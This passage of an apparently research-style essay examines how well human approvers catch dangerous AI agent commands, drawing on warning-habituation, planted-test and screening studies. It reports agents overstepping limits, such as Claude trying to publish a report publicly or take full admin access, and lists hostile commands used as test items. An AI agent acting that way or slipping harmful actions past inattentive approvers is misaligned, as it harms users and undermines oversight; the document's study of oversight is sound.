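Later experiments studied certificate warnings, which a browser shows when it can't confirm a website's identity. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues review several of these experiments in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). In *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine and colleagues observed that participants remembered how they had answered one warning and gave the same answer to the next, even when the risk had changed. In the bank experiment, too, everyone who withheld a password once went on withholding it. Testers therefore learn much less from a second dangerous request to the same person than from a first request to someone new.

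Sotirakopoulos and colleagues (2011) repeated a Carnegie Mellon experiment on certificate warnings, but used a more representative sample and let participants choose their browser. People did badly with all of the several warnings tested, with no significant difference between designs. Participants also behaved differently in the laboratory from how they said they would at home, and said this was because of the security the laboratory offered.

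If that explanation is true, the laboratory lowered the catch rate and may also have hidden real differences between the warnings, because someone who trusts the laboratory will click through a good warning as readily as a bad one. Comparisons between designs, which usually hold in an artificial setting, can therefore fail when trust is high enough. Participants may instead have made a careless choice and used the laboratory as an excuse. People's accounts of what they would do at home are weak evidence either way. Browser telemetry gives some support to the first reading, since Akhawe and Felt found that users in everyday life heeded most malware and phishing warnings, though users clicked through most of Chrome's certificate warnings.

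An experiment by Krol and colleagues (2012) has the same ambiguity. According to the summary in CybSafe's *Don't work. Can't work?*, they asked 120 people to try out an online tool, and a warning appeared when participants went to download a PDF. Everyone noticed the warning, and 81.7% downloaded the file anyway. The researchers blamed frequent exposure and false alarms, and over half of those who ignored the warning said they saw warnings every day. But the participants were also right in a sense, because a file that researchers hand out during a study is very unlikely to be malicious. Such a decision can only count as a miss if a sensible person in the participant's position would have believed the danger was real.

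Moving the experiment onto people's own computers removes some of this reassurance. Yang, Chen and colleagues had participants install a browser extension that warned of phishing, then sent them a survey link each week. On two occasions the link led to a fake survey site. Almost everyone who saw the warning there typed an incorrect password. People can do this deliberately to test a suspicious site, but follow-up interviews showed that only one person had done it on purpose. If a tester had counted wrong passwords as detected phishing, the result would have been almost perfect, even though these people had mostly tried to log in.

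### Habituation over minutes, days and weeks

Most of these studies infer habituation from what people did or said. Anderson, Vance and colleagues looked for it in the brain, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks activity through changes in blood flow. As people saw the same images repeatedly, activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply. It fell for both pictures of ordinary software and security warnings, but more for the warnings. The researchers conclude that habituation results naturally from how the brain works and is not a sign of laziness.

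In a further experiment, reported in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found a large drop in the brain's response by the second time a person saw a warning, and smaller drops after that. The theory behind this work is that the brain stores a model of what it has seen and compares each new sight with it. When the two match, the brain relies on the stored model and gives the new sight less attention.

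A scanner can't show whether anyone made a worse decision. Someone may recognise a familiar warning with very little visual effort and still refuse to proceed, just as a driver recognises a stop sign without reading it. This becomes a problem when the warning's content changes but its appearance doesn't. Vance and colleagues summarise experiments in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested this with paid online participants. In 2013 they showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed the message inside it. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In 2014 they showed the box at four different frequencies, and more frequent exposure cut the share who noticed immediately to about a third.

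Vance and colleagues object that such experiments squeeze an unrealistic number of warnings into a short session. People rarely see browser warnings, so showing many in quick succession exaggerates how bored an ordinary user would be. The objection is weaker for gates where prompts do come in bursts, such as a coding agent's requests to run commands. For those, Bravo-Lillo's design may be more realistic than a study that shows each person one warning.

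To study habituation over a longer period, Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains on each day of a working week while a camera tracked their eyes. Eye movements are a second measure of habituation, because people look at fewer points on an image they remember. Attention to the warnings declined over the week, recovering only partly between days.

The scanner experiment measured only attention, so the researchers ran another in which people installed apps on their phones over three weeks and received warnings about the permissions the apps requested. Adherence to the warnings fell substantially during that time. The experiments complement each other well because the second involved real decisions but could not show why they got worse, while the first had measured a decline in attention.

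Because rest only partly restores attention, a single test session can mislead in two ways. Newcomers who see ten prompts in an afternoon will be more attentive than a colleague who has been seeing them for months. But if the session contains hundreds of prompts, participants may be less attentive in the last few minutes than they would be at the start of an ordinary morning, after a night's rest.

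### Prompts that change, and prompts that demand a response

If habituation occurs because a warning matches a stored model, changing the warning's appearance should slow habituation. Anderson and colleagues designed a "polymorphic" warning, which looks different each time it appears. It held people's attention substantially better than a conventional warning, both in the scanner and in an experiment that tracked mouse movements.

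*Tuning Out Security Warnings* tested whether the benefit lasts. The researchers had earlier tried twelve variations and kept the four that held attention best: adding a symbol such as an exclamation mark, turning the background red, making the box jiggle, and making it zoom in. Over the working week, people habituated much less to the changing warnings than to the fixed ones. In the phone experiment, adherence still fell among people who got changing warnings, but more slowly than among those who got fixed ones, and it remained high after three weeks.

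Three weeks of testing shows that people don't immediately learn to ignore the changing prompts, but it gives little evidence about what happens after a year, when the red box and the jiggling box may both have become familiar. Anyone who repeats the experiment with a human approval step should also include plenty of harmless requests, because a red prompt might only make people refuse more of everything. Changing prompts also create a security risk, because users who are used to them will find it harder to spot a forged one.

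A change of colour draws the eye to a warning box, but the danger is usually in one detail inside it, such as a file path, a recipient or the name of a program's publisher. Some designs therefore make the user do more than look. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007) randomised the position of the buttons so that users could not click from memory. In risky situations, people ignored this warning less often than a conventional one. However, a user can still find the right button without reading anything else. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues have worked on designs that direct users to the decisive detail, for example by requiring them to type the publisher's name before they can continue.

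This approach works only if the designer knows in advance which field is decisive and can display it. In the "cargo build" example, the user would have learned nothing about the stolen key from typing out the command. Forced steps also take time on every harmless request, and people can learn to copy a name without thinking. Forced steps make most sense for a small number of irreversible actions, and a tester should check whether they still help at the fiftieth prompt.

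### Choosing a design

Anyone planning a study has to make the same few decisions these researchers made. The evidence suggests whether each decision raises or lowers the measured catch rate relative to the rate in real work.

| Choice | Likely effect on the measured catch rate | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Participants play a role and risk nothing of their own | Too low | One direct experiment with small groups |
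| Instructions tell participants to behave securely | Too high | Moderate; a passing hint had no measurable effect |
| Participants do nothing except judge prompts | Too high | Mostly reasoning, since prompts normally interrupt other work |
| Participants trust the researchers to keep them safe | Too low | Participants' own explanations |
| Few harmless prompts come before the dangerous one | Too high where real prompts are frequent | Good |
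| Many prompts arrive in one short session | Too low where real prompts are rare | Good |
| Newcomers attend a single session | Too high for experienced staff | Good for attention, and one field experiment on decisions |

These effects can offset one another, so a study with several flaws may produce a realistic figure by luck. The flaws are still worth fixing, because nobody would know whether the effects had cancelled out.

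Suppose a company wants to test the screen on which its accounts staff approve payments to suppliers. The dangerous request is an invoice on which a fraudster has changed the supplier's bank details. Staff can't risk the company's real money, but the company could give each participant a bonus and deduct from it for mistakes. Online experiments suggest that the prospect of losing money changes how people respond to security dialogs. Penalizing only the approval of fraud would reveal what the study is about, so it is better to deduct for every kind of error, including miscoded invoices and genuine payments held up for no reason, roughly in proportion to what each would cost the company.

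The cover story could be a trial of new accounting software, which is believable and explains why someone is watching. Participants would spend most of their time entering and coding invoices, with approvals coming up along the way, and would have a deadline similar to the usual one. The experimenter should not prompt participants as Egelman and colleagues did when they told people to check that an order was ready. They had a good reason, but here such a prompt would amount to the company vouching for the payment.

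If staff normally approve 60 payments a day, making the fraudulent invoice the third payment would test people who are still getting used to the task. The company could instead run the test over two days, make the fraudulent invoice the 20th payment for some participants and the 100th for others, and compare the results. Some of the harmless invoices should also show new bank details, because legitimate suppliers do change banks. If all the harmless invoices look routine, an approver can score perfectly by stopping anything unusual, and the false-alarm rate will be misleadingly low.

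Each participant should get only one fraudulent invoice if the aim is to measure people who don't expect one, since anyone who catches the first will be on the alert for more. This makes the study expensive, because estimating a catch rate of around 64% to within ten percentage points takes about 90 people. Few companies have that many accounts staff. Students could make up the shortfall, but they have not spent months looking at the same approval screen, and the effect of those months is part of what the company needs to test. An estimate from a smaller group of real staff will have a wider margin of error but be more relevant.

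After the session, the experimenter should ask what each participant noticed, why they approved or stopped the fraudulent invoice, and whether they had guessed the study's purpose. The company should decide beforehand what to do about those who guessed. Dropping them after seeing the results would let it pick the catch rate it preferred, and the people most likely to guess may also be the most likely to catch a fraud.

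## Planting dangerous requests in AI agent approvals

A planted test puts a harmless imitation of a dangerous request in front of an approver who is busy with other work. Testing accounts staff this way would take a cover story and two days of invented invoices. Testing someone who approves an AI agent's requests is easier, because software already controls what the approver sees and what happens after they click. A tester can change only one prompt in a hundred.

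In their proposal for banks, Hsu and colleagues call this habituation testing. The tester periodically inserts proposals that are harmless but materially incorrect, intercepts them before they take effect, and measures how many the reviewers catch. The draft describes the method in a few sentences and doesn't specify the choice of proposals, their frequency or the pass mark. The name is slightly misleading, because habituation is a decline and a single catch rate can't show one. A team that catches 40% may have grown tired of prompts, or may never have known what to look for. To distinguish between these, the tester has to compare the catch rate after few prompts with the rate after many.

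### Running a planted test

The best dangerous requests to plant are based on things agents have tried to do. Anthropic describes some that its automated check stopped inside the company. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. When asked to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to use a role with full administrative control. Both would make good planted requests because they follow naturally from the task, so the approver has to notice that the agent has gone too far. Hsu and colleagues suggest incorrect proposals, which test whether reviewers check the agent's work. A payment for the wrong amount would test this, but a fraudster would get the amount right and change the account number. The test needs both kinds of request if the claim covers attackers as well as mistakes.

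The tester should grade the requests by difficulty before anyone sees them, based on what an approver needs in order to recognise the danger. The easiest are obviously dangerous, such as "rm -rf /", which tries to delete everything on the machine. Others depend on context, such as opening a file of cloud passwords during a task that doesn't need them. In the hardest, the danger is inside a script that the command runs. Zhong and colleagues cite a report of such a case, in which the approval prompt showed only "python3 setup.py", a routine-looking command that runs whatever code the file contains.

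One way to check the grading is to show the prompts to a few security engineers, tell them that some are dangerous, and give them unlimited time. If they can't find the danger from what is on the screen, the request tests the display rather than the approver. Each dangerous request should also have a harmless twin, so that approvers can't pass by rejecting everything that looks suspicious. Some genuine invoices should show new bank details for the same reason. The twin of "rm -rf /" could be "rm -rf dist/", which usually deletes only a folder that the next build will recreate.

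The planted request should follow a run of realistic, harmless ones and match them in length and style, including in the agent's explanation above the prompt. The tester should choose its position at random before the session starts, perhaps the 10th, 40th or 80th prompt. Every reviewer should work through the same number of prompts, because otherwise only the fastest reviewers may reach the 80th.

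One way to keep the approval of a planted request from doing damage is to change only the text on the screen, so that approving it still runs the harmless command the agent proposed. The other, which Hsu and colleagues propose, is to insert an invented request and block it after the decision. Changing the text is safer, because a fault in the test software would at worst run the original command. But a refusal then stops legitimate work, so the software has to let the agent try again. With either method, the tester should use fake passwords and addresses that lead nowhere, in case someone copies the command into another window. The software must also discard any "don't ask again" click on a planted prompt, which could otherwise give the agent lasting permission to do the dangerous thing. Before involving anyone else, the tester should approve every planted request and confirm that nothing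 ran.

For each prompt, including harmless ones, the software should record the displayed text, the decision, the time from display to click, and anything the approver opened or asked in between. Only the decision counts towards the catch rate, because scoring activity or confidence can make oversight seem to work when it doesn't. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants tested the code and looked at its output, but none of their checks could have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied substantially.

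The tester should begin the debrief with the same questions as after a laboratory session, before revealing which request was planted and that nothing ran. People will tell their colleagues about the test after their debrief, so it helps to test a whole team within a few days. Hsu and colleagues add that such tests need labour protections and safeguards against punitive use.

A team of 20 developers who each get one planted request a quarter would produce 80 decisions a year, enough to estimate a catch rate near 50% to within about 11 percentage points. One of the open research questions Hsu and colleagues list is whether the catch rate predicts how the same people would respond to a real emergency.

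### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic reported a large planted test in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers (labelled "paid developers" in a chart published with the results) for a coding study in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

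The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. If the commands were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 16%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not change with session length. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed only six that they stopped.

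Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the experiment measures the group's catch rate but not any individual's. Perhaps one tester in seven would catch nearly every such command and the others almost none, or perhaps everyone would catch about one in seven. A company could assign the reviews to the careful people in the first case but not in the second. The design was still reasonable because the experiment measures people who aren't expecting danger, and a thousand first encounters are a good way to do that.

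The study environment is a more serious problem. Someone who approves a destructive command in a sandbox, with none of their own code at stake, may have read it and decided that it didn't matter. This would be normal behaviour, since practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that their permission decisions depend partly on the agent's environment. In the bank experiment by Schechter and colleagues, 64% of people using their own accounts heeded the final warning, compared with 37% of those playing a role, which gives a rough idea of the possible effect. If Anthropic's setting had reduced the catch rate in the same proportion, the true rate would be about 24%. For people to match auto mode, the setting would have to have reduced their catch rate by a factor of more than six.

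Anthropic also found that serious unrequested harm was more common in real sessions under manual approval than in auto mode. That comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, so it is better evidence for the direction of the result than for its size.

The effect of knowing about the evaluation is harder to guess. People usually take more care when someone is watching, which would make 13.6% too high. But these testers believed they were in a coding study, and many may have tried to show they were diligent by finishing the coding quickly. Interviews afterwards about what they thought was being studied would have helped, but Anthropic's report doesn't mention any.

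Habituation may explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but so may a difference between the testers who saw the dangerous prompt early and those who saw it late. The report doesn't say that the prompt's position was random, and people who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may make up most of the late group. Suppose half the testers catch 30% of dangerous commands, the other half catch 4%, and neither rate changes during a session. Early in a session the average is 17%. If 96% of the people who face the command after 50 prompts come from the half that catches 4%, the late average is 5%.

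Comparing the same people over time avoids this problem. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents submitted to public software projects. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of their records to 36.8% in the later part, and they wrote fewer comments on the code. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. However, the researchers did not know which submissions were bad, and if the agents had improved, more approvals and fewer comments would be the right response. Together with the laboratory work on repeated warnings, the study makes a real decline in Anthropic's experiment more likely. But it can't confirm a drop of 12 percentage points, and reviewing code over months is not much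 like answering prompts for an afternoon.

Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so nobody can calculate how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they also refused 13.6% of harmless prompts, they could not tell the two apart. The nearest substitute is the rate at which Claude Code's users reject prompts in everyday work, which is 3%. Nearly all everyday prompts are presumably harmless. Combining the two rates gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.8, which is poor but better than chance. The rates come from different groups of people in different settings, so this is only a guess at the testers' skill.

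Judging auto mode also requires a false-alarm rate, since a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. Anthropic doesn't report one for this experiment. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, the check refuses at least one action in about 10% of sessions. A session usually contains many actions, so the check isn't blocking most of them, but nobody has reported how many of the refusals were correct.

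The report doesn't list the dangerous commands either, or break down the results by command, which makes both figures harder to interpret. Auto mode is designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, so commands chosen from those categories would favor it. The testers missed most of the commands, even though changing only the prompt's text may have made them easier to spot than in a real attack, because they would have been unrelated to what the agent was discussing.

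Anthropic published the experiment in the same article that announced auto mode as the default, a change it had commercial reasons to want. Auto mode lets its models work longer without interruption, and Anthropic reports that business customers who use it produce about 25% more code submissions. Using an outside vendor gives some protection against bias in recording the decisions, but not in choosing the commands or deciding which results to publish. Anthropic also hired two outside firms to attack its agents, but those firms tested the software, not the people. Publishing the commands and the individual decisions would resolve most of these doubts.

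The evidence is fairly good for the decision Anthropic faced, because the gap between 14% and 89% is too large for any one of these flaws to explain easily. It is much weaker as an estimate of how often developers working on their own code would catch a dangerous command. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and the experiment does little to show how well they would do it.

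### A game with 409,000 decisions

A 2026 browser game provides the breakdown by command that Anthropic's report lacks. Players approve or deny an AI coding agent's commands against the clock, knowing that some are threats. According to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players made 409,000 decisions over more than 40,000 rounds. They missed about a third of the threats on average, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of threat.

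| Threat | Example | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting every file on the machine | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Adding a scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Installing a package whose name imitates a well-known one | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task | Opening the file that holds cloud passwords | 35.0% |
| The most-missed single command | "npm run analyze" | 64.7% |

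The last command runs a JavaScript project's "analyze" script, which in the game also sends a report to an outside server. The script's text appears in the agent's log just above the prompt, but about two thirds of players approved the command. Players missed the game's three commands of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send out data or run outside code.

A tester could therefore get very different catch rates from these players by choosing different commands. Using only obviously destructive commands would give a catch rate of 88%, while using only "npm run analyze" would give 35%. Such figures don't mean much unless the tester says which commands produced them, and the same applies to Anthropic's 13.6%. The phrase "clearly dangerous" suggests that Anthropic's commands were relatively easy to spot, in which case its testers would have done even worse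 on commands like "npm run analyze".

Players also blocked many harmless commands. They refused 59% of requests to fetch packages from the company's internal server, 45% of requests to delete old build files, and 43% of requests to stop a program that was occupying a network port. They blocked "npm run analyze" less often, at 35%. They seem to have judged commands largely by how alarming the words looked, which helps them catch "rm -rf /" but is likely to miss a harmful script with a dull name.

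35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. So about two in five of the players who caught every threat also blocked a lot of legitimate work. Another 7% of players approved everything.

Some of the commands had no clear right answer. Players approved "cat ~/.zshrc", which displays a user's command-line settings, 45.9% of the time. Some developers keep passwords in that file, but many keep nothing secret there. The game counts approval as a miss, though a developer who knows what is in their file could reasonably approve the command. A planted test should leave out such requests or state in advance what the file contains.

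The game is less useful as evidence of fatigue. Miss rates fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end of each round, but the game's author suggests that players may have been rushing to fit in a few more commands before time ran out.

### Approvals outside programming

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people who don't work in software and reported both kinds of error. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who had to decide on every action stopped about 60% of the seven and let through 94.1% of the necessary ones, a false-alarm rate of about 6%. This gives a *d′*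 of roughly 1.8. They averaged eight seconds per decision.

Here too, approval rates varied widely between actions. Only 20.6% approved a public post saying the user was travelling, whereas 88.2% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Yan counts the call as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but many people would be glad of it. Without the call, the overall catch rate rises from 60% to 68%. Yan distinguishes between whether the task called for an action and whether the user would want it, which are easy to confuse in a planted test.

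In a second group, a language model approved eight of the eighteen actions, all of them necessary, and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. This group stopped 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the first group, though the difference could be due to chance. There was therefore no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful. Eighteen actions are too few to tire anyone, so filtering might still help in a long session. But the result is a reason to test filtering before relying on it, particularly since people might be expected to look harder at actions the software has singled out.

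A third group set rules in advance to allow, forbid, or be asked about each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the overreach the assistant asked them about. This group stopped about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on every action, yet the groups reported feeling similarly in control. The participants had no money or data of their own at risk, so Yan's figures, like Anthropic's, may understate how careful people would be in real life.

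### Comparing the game with the experiment

Players in the game caught about two thirds of the threats, and Anthropic's testers caught about a seventh. This difference does not isolate the effect of warning people. The players had volunteered for a game about spotting threats, and some may have played several times. About 34% of the commands they saw were threats, which by itself tends to raise the catch rate, while each of Anthropic's testers faced a single threat among dozens of ordinary prompts. The game's time limit probably lowered the players' catch rate. The commands also differed, and the game's results show how much the choice of commands affects the catch rate.

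Players stopped 88% of obviously destructive commands, so many people can recognise that kind of danger when looking for it is their only job. Anthropic's testers, who were trying to get some coding done, stopped 14% of commands that the company considered clearly dangerous. Unless the testers knew far less than the players, most of their misses probably happened because they didn't read the prompt or didn't care about the outcome. A lesson on dangerous commands would do little to fix either problem.

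A command like "npm run analyze" poses a different problem, because most players approved it even though they were looking for threats. Showing what the script does in the approval prompt, or limiting what any script can reach, would probably help more than telling developers to pay more attention.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving every developer the same coding task and the same mix of commands. The tester would warn a random half that one request will be dangerous, and show a random half of each group the full effects of every command. If the warning raises the catch rate for obvious dangers and the fuller display raises it for hidden ones, both explanations are right. If neither makes much difference, the developers may not care what happens in a test environment, and the next test should use their own projects.

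## How rare threats and awareness of testing change the results

Players of the browser game knew to look for threats, and about a third of the commands they saw contained one, whereas a developer at work may see thousands of harmless commands between dangerous ones. Most of the evidence on how much expecting threats and seeing them often raise the catch rate comes from older inspection work, such as reading mammograms and screening luggage.

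### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists call the share of cases that contain a target its prevalence, or base rate. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual attention at Harvard Medical School, demonstrated it with Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Participants searched cluttered pictures for tools in an artificial version of baggage screening. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists later studies that found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards and signs of cancer.

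Wolfe's group later ran an experiment with X-ray images of bags containing guns and knives, which he describes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. Other researchers had people watch several surveillance cameras for two hours, as reported in FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013). The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports the results of a third group's analysis of Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item.

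| Task | How often targets appeared | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in cluttered pictures | 50% of pictures | 7% |
| | 10% | 16% |
| | 1% | 30% |
| Guns and knives in bags | 50% of bags | About 20% |
| | 2% | About 40% |
| Threats on surveillance video | 25 in two hours | 25% |
| | 2 in two hours | About 45% |
| Illegal items in Airport Scanner | Each kind more than 1% of the time | 8% |
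| | Each kind less than 0.15% of the time | 73% |

The game's figures are the most dramatic but the hardest to interpret, because players also get more practice at recognising the common items. Wolfe's baggage experiment avoids this problem by using the same weapons at both base rates. But only the game shows that people who regularly meet illegal items can still miss the rare kinds, so the frequency of each kind seems to matter as well as the overall frequency of danger. A developer who often refuses careless deletions may therefore be no better prepared to spot a stolen key.

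The usual explanation is that when targets are rare, people need stronger evidence before they report one and stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies in which searchers looked at fewer objects in each image as targets became rarer. At a permission prompt, a person might similarly dismiss a strange file path as probably fine, or stop reading before they reach it.

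*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one. Their criterion for reporting shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

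A shift like this can look like an improvement because colleagues would be interrupted less often and nobody would notice the extra misses. If rarity moves the careful approver's criterion from 0.61 to 1.0, the catch rate falls from 80% to 67%, and false alarms among 10,000 requests fall from about 200 to about 70.

### Attempts to correct the effect

In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of improving detection of rare targets, which *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises. These included having people search in pairs, slowing their responses, and adding other targets that appeared often. The only method that worked was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they were right. The bursts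 also increased false alarms.

Later attempts show why simple fixes to a human approval step may disappoint. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not help. Filming them improved detection overall, but the gap between rare and common targets remained. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled a target removed the effect completely, but they had to select something in every image. The effect returned when researchers also asked whether the selected item really was a target. A prompt that asked developers to name the riskiest part of a command before approving it might fail in the same way.

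Some errors have a simpler cause. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who keep answering "no target" can get into a rhythm and press the button too soon. An approver who has clicked "allow" fifty times may do the same. An undo button would help with that kind of slip if the action can be undone.

Caruso and colleagues found that rarity shifted the criterion more when people learned after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, they learn nearly every time that there was nothing to find. Developers seldom learn whether an approval was correct, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect of rarity on them. In some tasks where people sort ambiguous items without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and they begin to count milder cases as targets.

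### Rare malicious emails

Permission prompts and emails are both mostly text, so email experiments are closer to the approver's task than searches for knives. In *Hacking The Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock had participants handle 300 emails in simulated clerical work. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages, and those at 1% were significantly more likely to succeed. However, the experiment was small, with 33 students according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019). Each participant at the 1% rate received only three attacks, so if the groups were equal in size, the result at that rate depends on 33 decisions by 11 people.

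Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which better filters leave fewer attacks, and people then become worse at catching the ones that remain. This is a reason to retest people after installing a filter, but hardly a reason to do without one. If 500 attacks reach staff who miss 20%, 100 succeed. If a filter removes 90% of the attacks and the miss rate doubles, 20 succeed. The filter would increase the number of successful attacks only if the miss rate rose more than tenfold, which is impossible if it starts at 20%.

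Later results are mixed. Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, found that rare phishing can reduce sensitivity, which differs from the pattern in visual search, but their participants did little better than chance. In a master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) tried to replicate the effect with real emails and phishing rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%. Miss rates, sensitivity and criterion did not differ significantly between the groups. This doesn't rule out an effect, but it does show that testers can't take a correction factor from baggage screening and apply it to email. Within visual search, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* also found no increase in misses for rare targets, possibly because the task was easy.

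Testing a permission prompt with many threats probably overstates its catch rate, but nobody knows by how much. Base rates at real gates are also lower than in most of the evidence. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues analysed set the low rate between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%.

### The same cancers in live work and in a declared test

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the workload of 14 radiologists at a working breast-screening service over nine months. They gave the images invented names and dates of birth, and blocked the results from entering the official records. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal report. They had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. Later, six of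 them read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in live work and 12% of the same cancers in the declared session. Their false-alarm rate was 20% in live work and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance. The practice had missed 15 cancers in live work, and seven of those were found by all six radiologists in the session.

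Rarity and awareness both changed between the two settings, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Evans and colleagues attribute the gap to rarity, and argue that radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real. That is reasonable, but a radiologist who knows that researchers are scoring every answer may also look harder. The rates don't quite fit a simple change of criterion, since *d′* is about 1.4 in live work and 1.8 in the session, although 50 cancers are too few to draw a firm conclusion from this difference. A hospital that relied on the declared session would have believed its miss rate was less than half the rate measured in the planted tests.

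Even the planted tests may have overstated how many cancers are found in normal practice, because they raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Evans and colleagues considered this change too small to matter. But an analysis of Airport Scanner data found that detection followed the logarithm of an item's frequency. If the same is true of cancers, going from 0.3% to 1% has about as much effect as going from 3% to 10%.

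### Fictitious weapons at the airport

Airports have planted tests in security screeners' live work for decades. Threat Image Projection, which many countries require, adds the image of a weapon or explosive to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners should press a button when they see it. The software then reveals that the threat was fake, and the screener can check the bag again without it. Becker and colleagues write that in the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

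These scores measure individual ability only if each person sees enough images. A screener who detects 80% of threats in the long run can easily score anywhere from 65% to 95% by chance in a month with 20 threat images. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005), Hofer and Schwaninger therefore recommend combining data over longer periods, and they also recommend a large library of images that represents the items screeners must find. An image's difficulty depends on the object, its angle, what lies on top of it and how cluttered the bag is, so two screeners with the same score may have taken tests of different difficulty.

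Covert tests, in which inspectors carry imitation weapons or explosives through a checkpoint, can give a very different impression. ABC News reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (2015) that undercover Department of Homeland Security teams got prohibited items through in 67 of 70 attempts. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites this as a 95% miss rate for baggage screeners, but the tests covered more than baggage. In one test, an inspector set off an alarm, and the officer who searched him missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

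The United States does not publish its projection scores, so outsiders can't compare the two kinds of test directly. The results would probably differ even if both tests were accurate. Threat Image Projection is a component test of how well an operator spots threats on a screen, and every projected threat is in the image. A covert test is end-to-end, and the inspector can hide the threat where the X-ray operator never sees it. If screeners had a high projection score but failed a covert test, it would therefore make sense to check body searches and the handling of alarms before retraining the people who read X-rays.

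Threat Image Projection also changes the performance it measures. Becker and colleagues tested this in the laboratory with 102 students, who searched for a T among misshapen Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials that all contained a T, with feedback after each, improved detection in the ordinary trials without a measurable increase in false alarms. In later experiments with two kinds of target, people improved mostly on whichever kind appeared more often in the added trials. The added trials seem to have worked by making those targets feel more common.

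Trained officers responded similarly. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, US airport screeners examined five sets of bags, and threats were common only in the fourth. They got better at detecting threats in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. The benefit is not guaranteed in every field, though. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into simulated breast screening was no better than having two people read each image.

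### Evidence that looks like casework

Forensic laboratories regularly take proficiency tests to keep their accreditation. In a declared test, the analyst knows that the sample is a test and that someone else has the answer. A blind test is disguised as evidence from a crime. It also tests more of the laboratory's work, including how staff receive and store the evidence and write the report.

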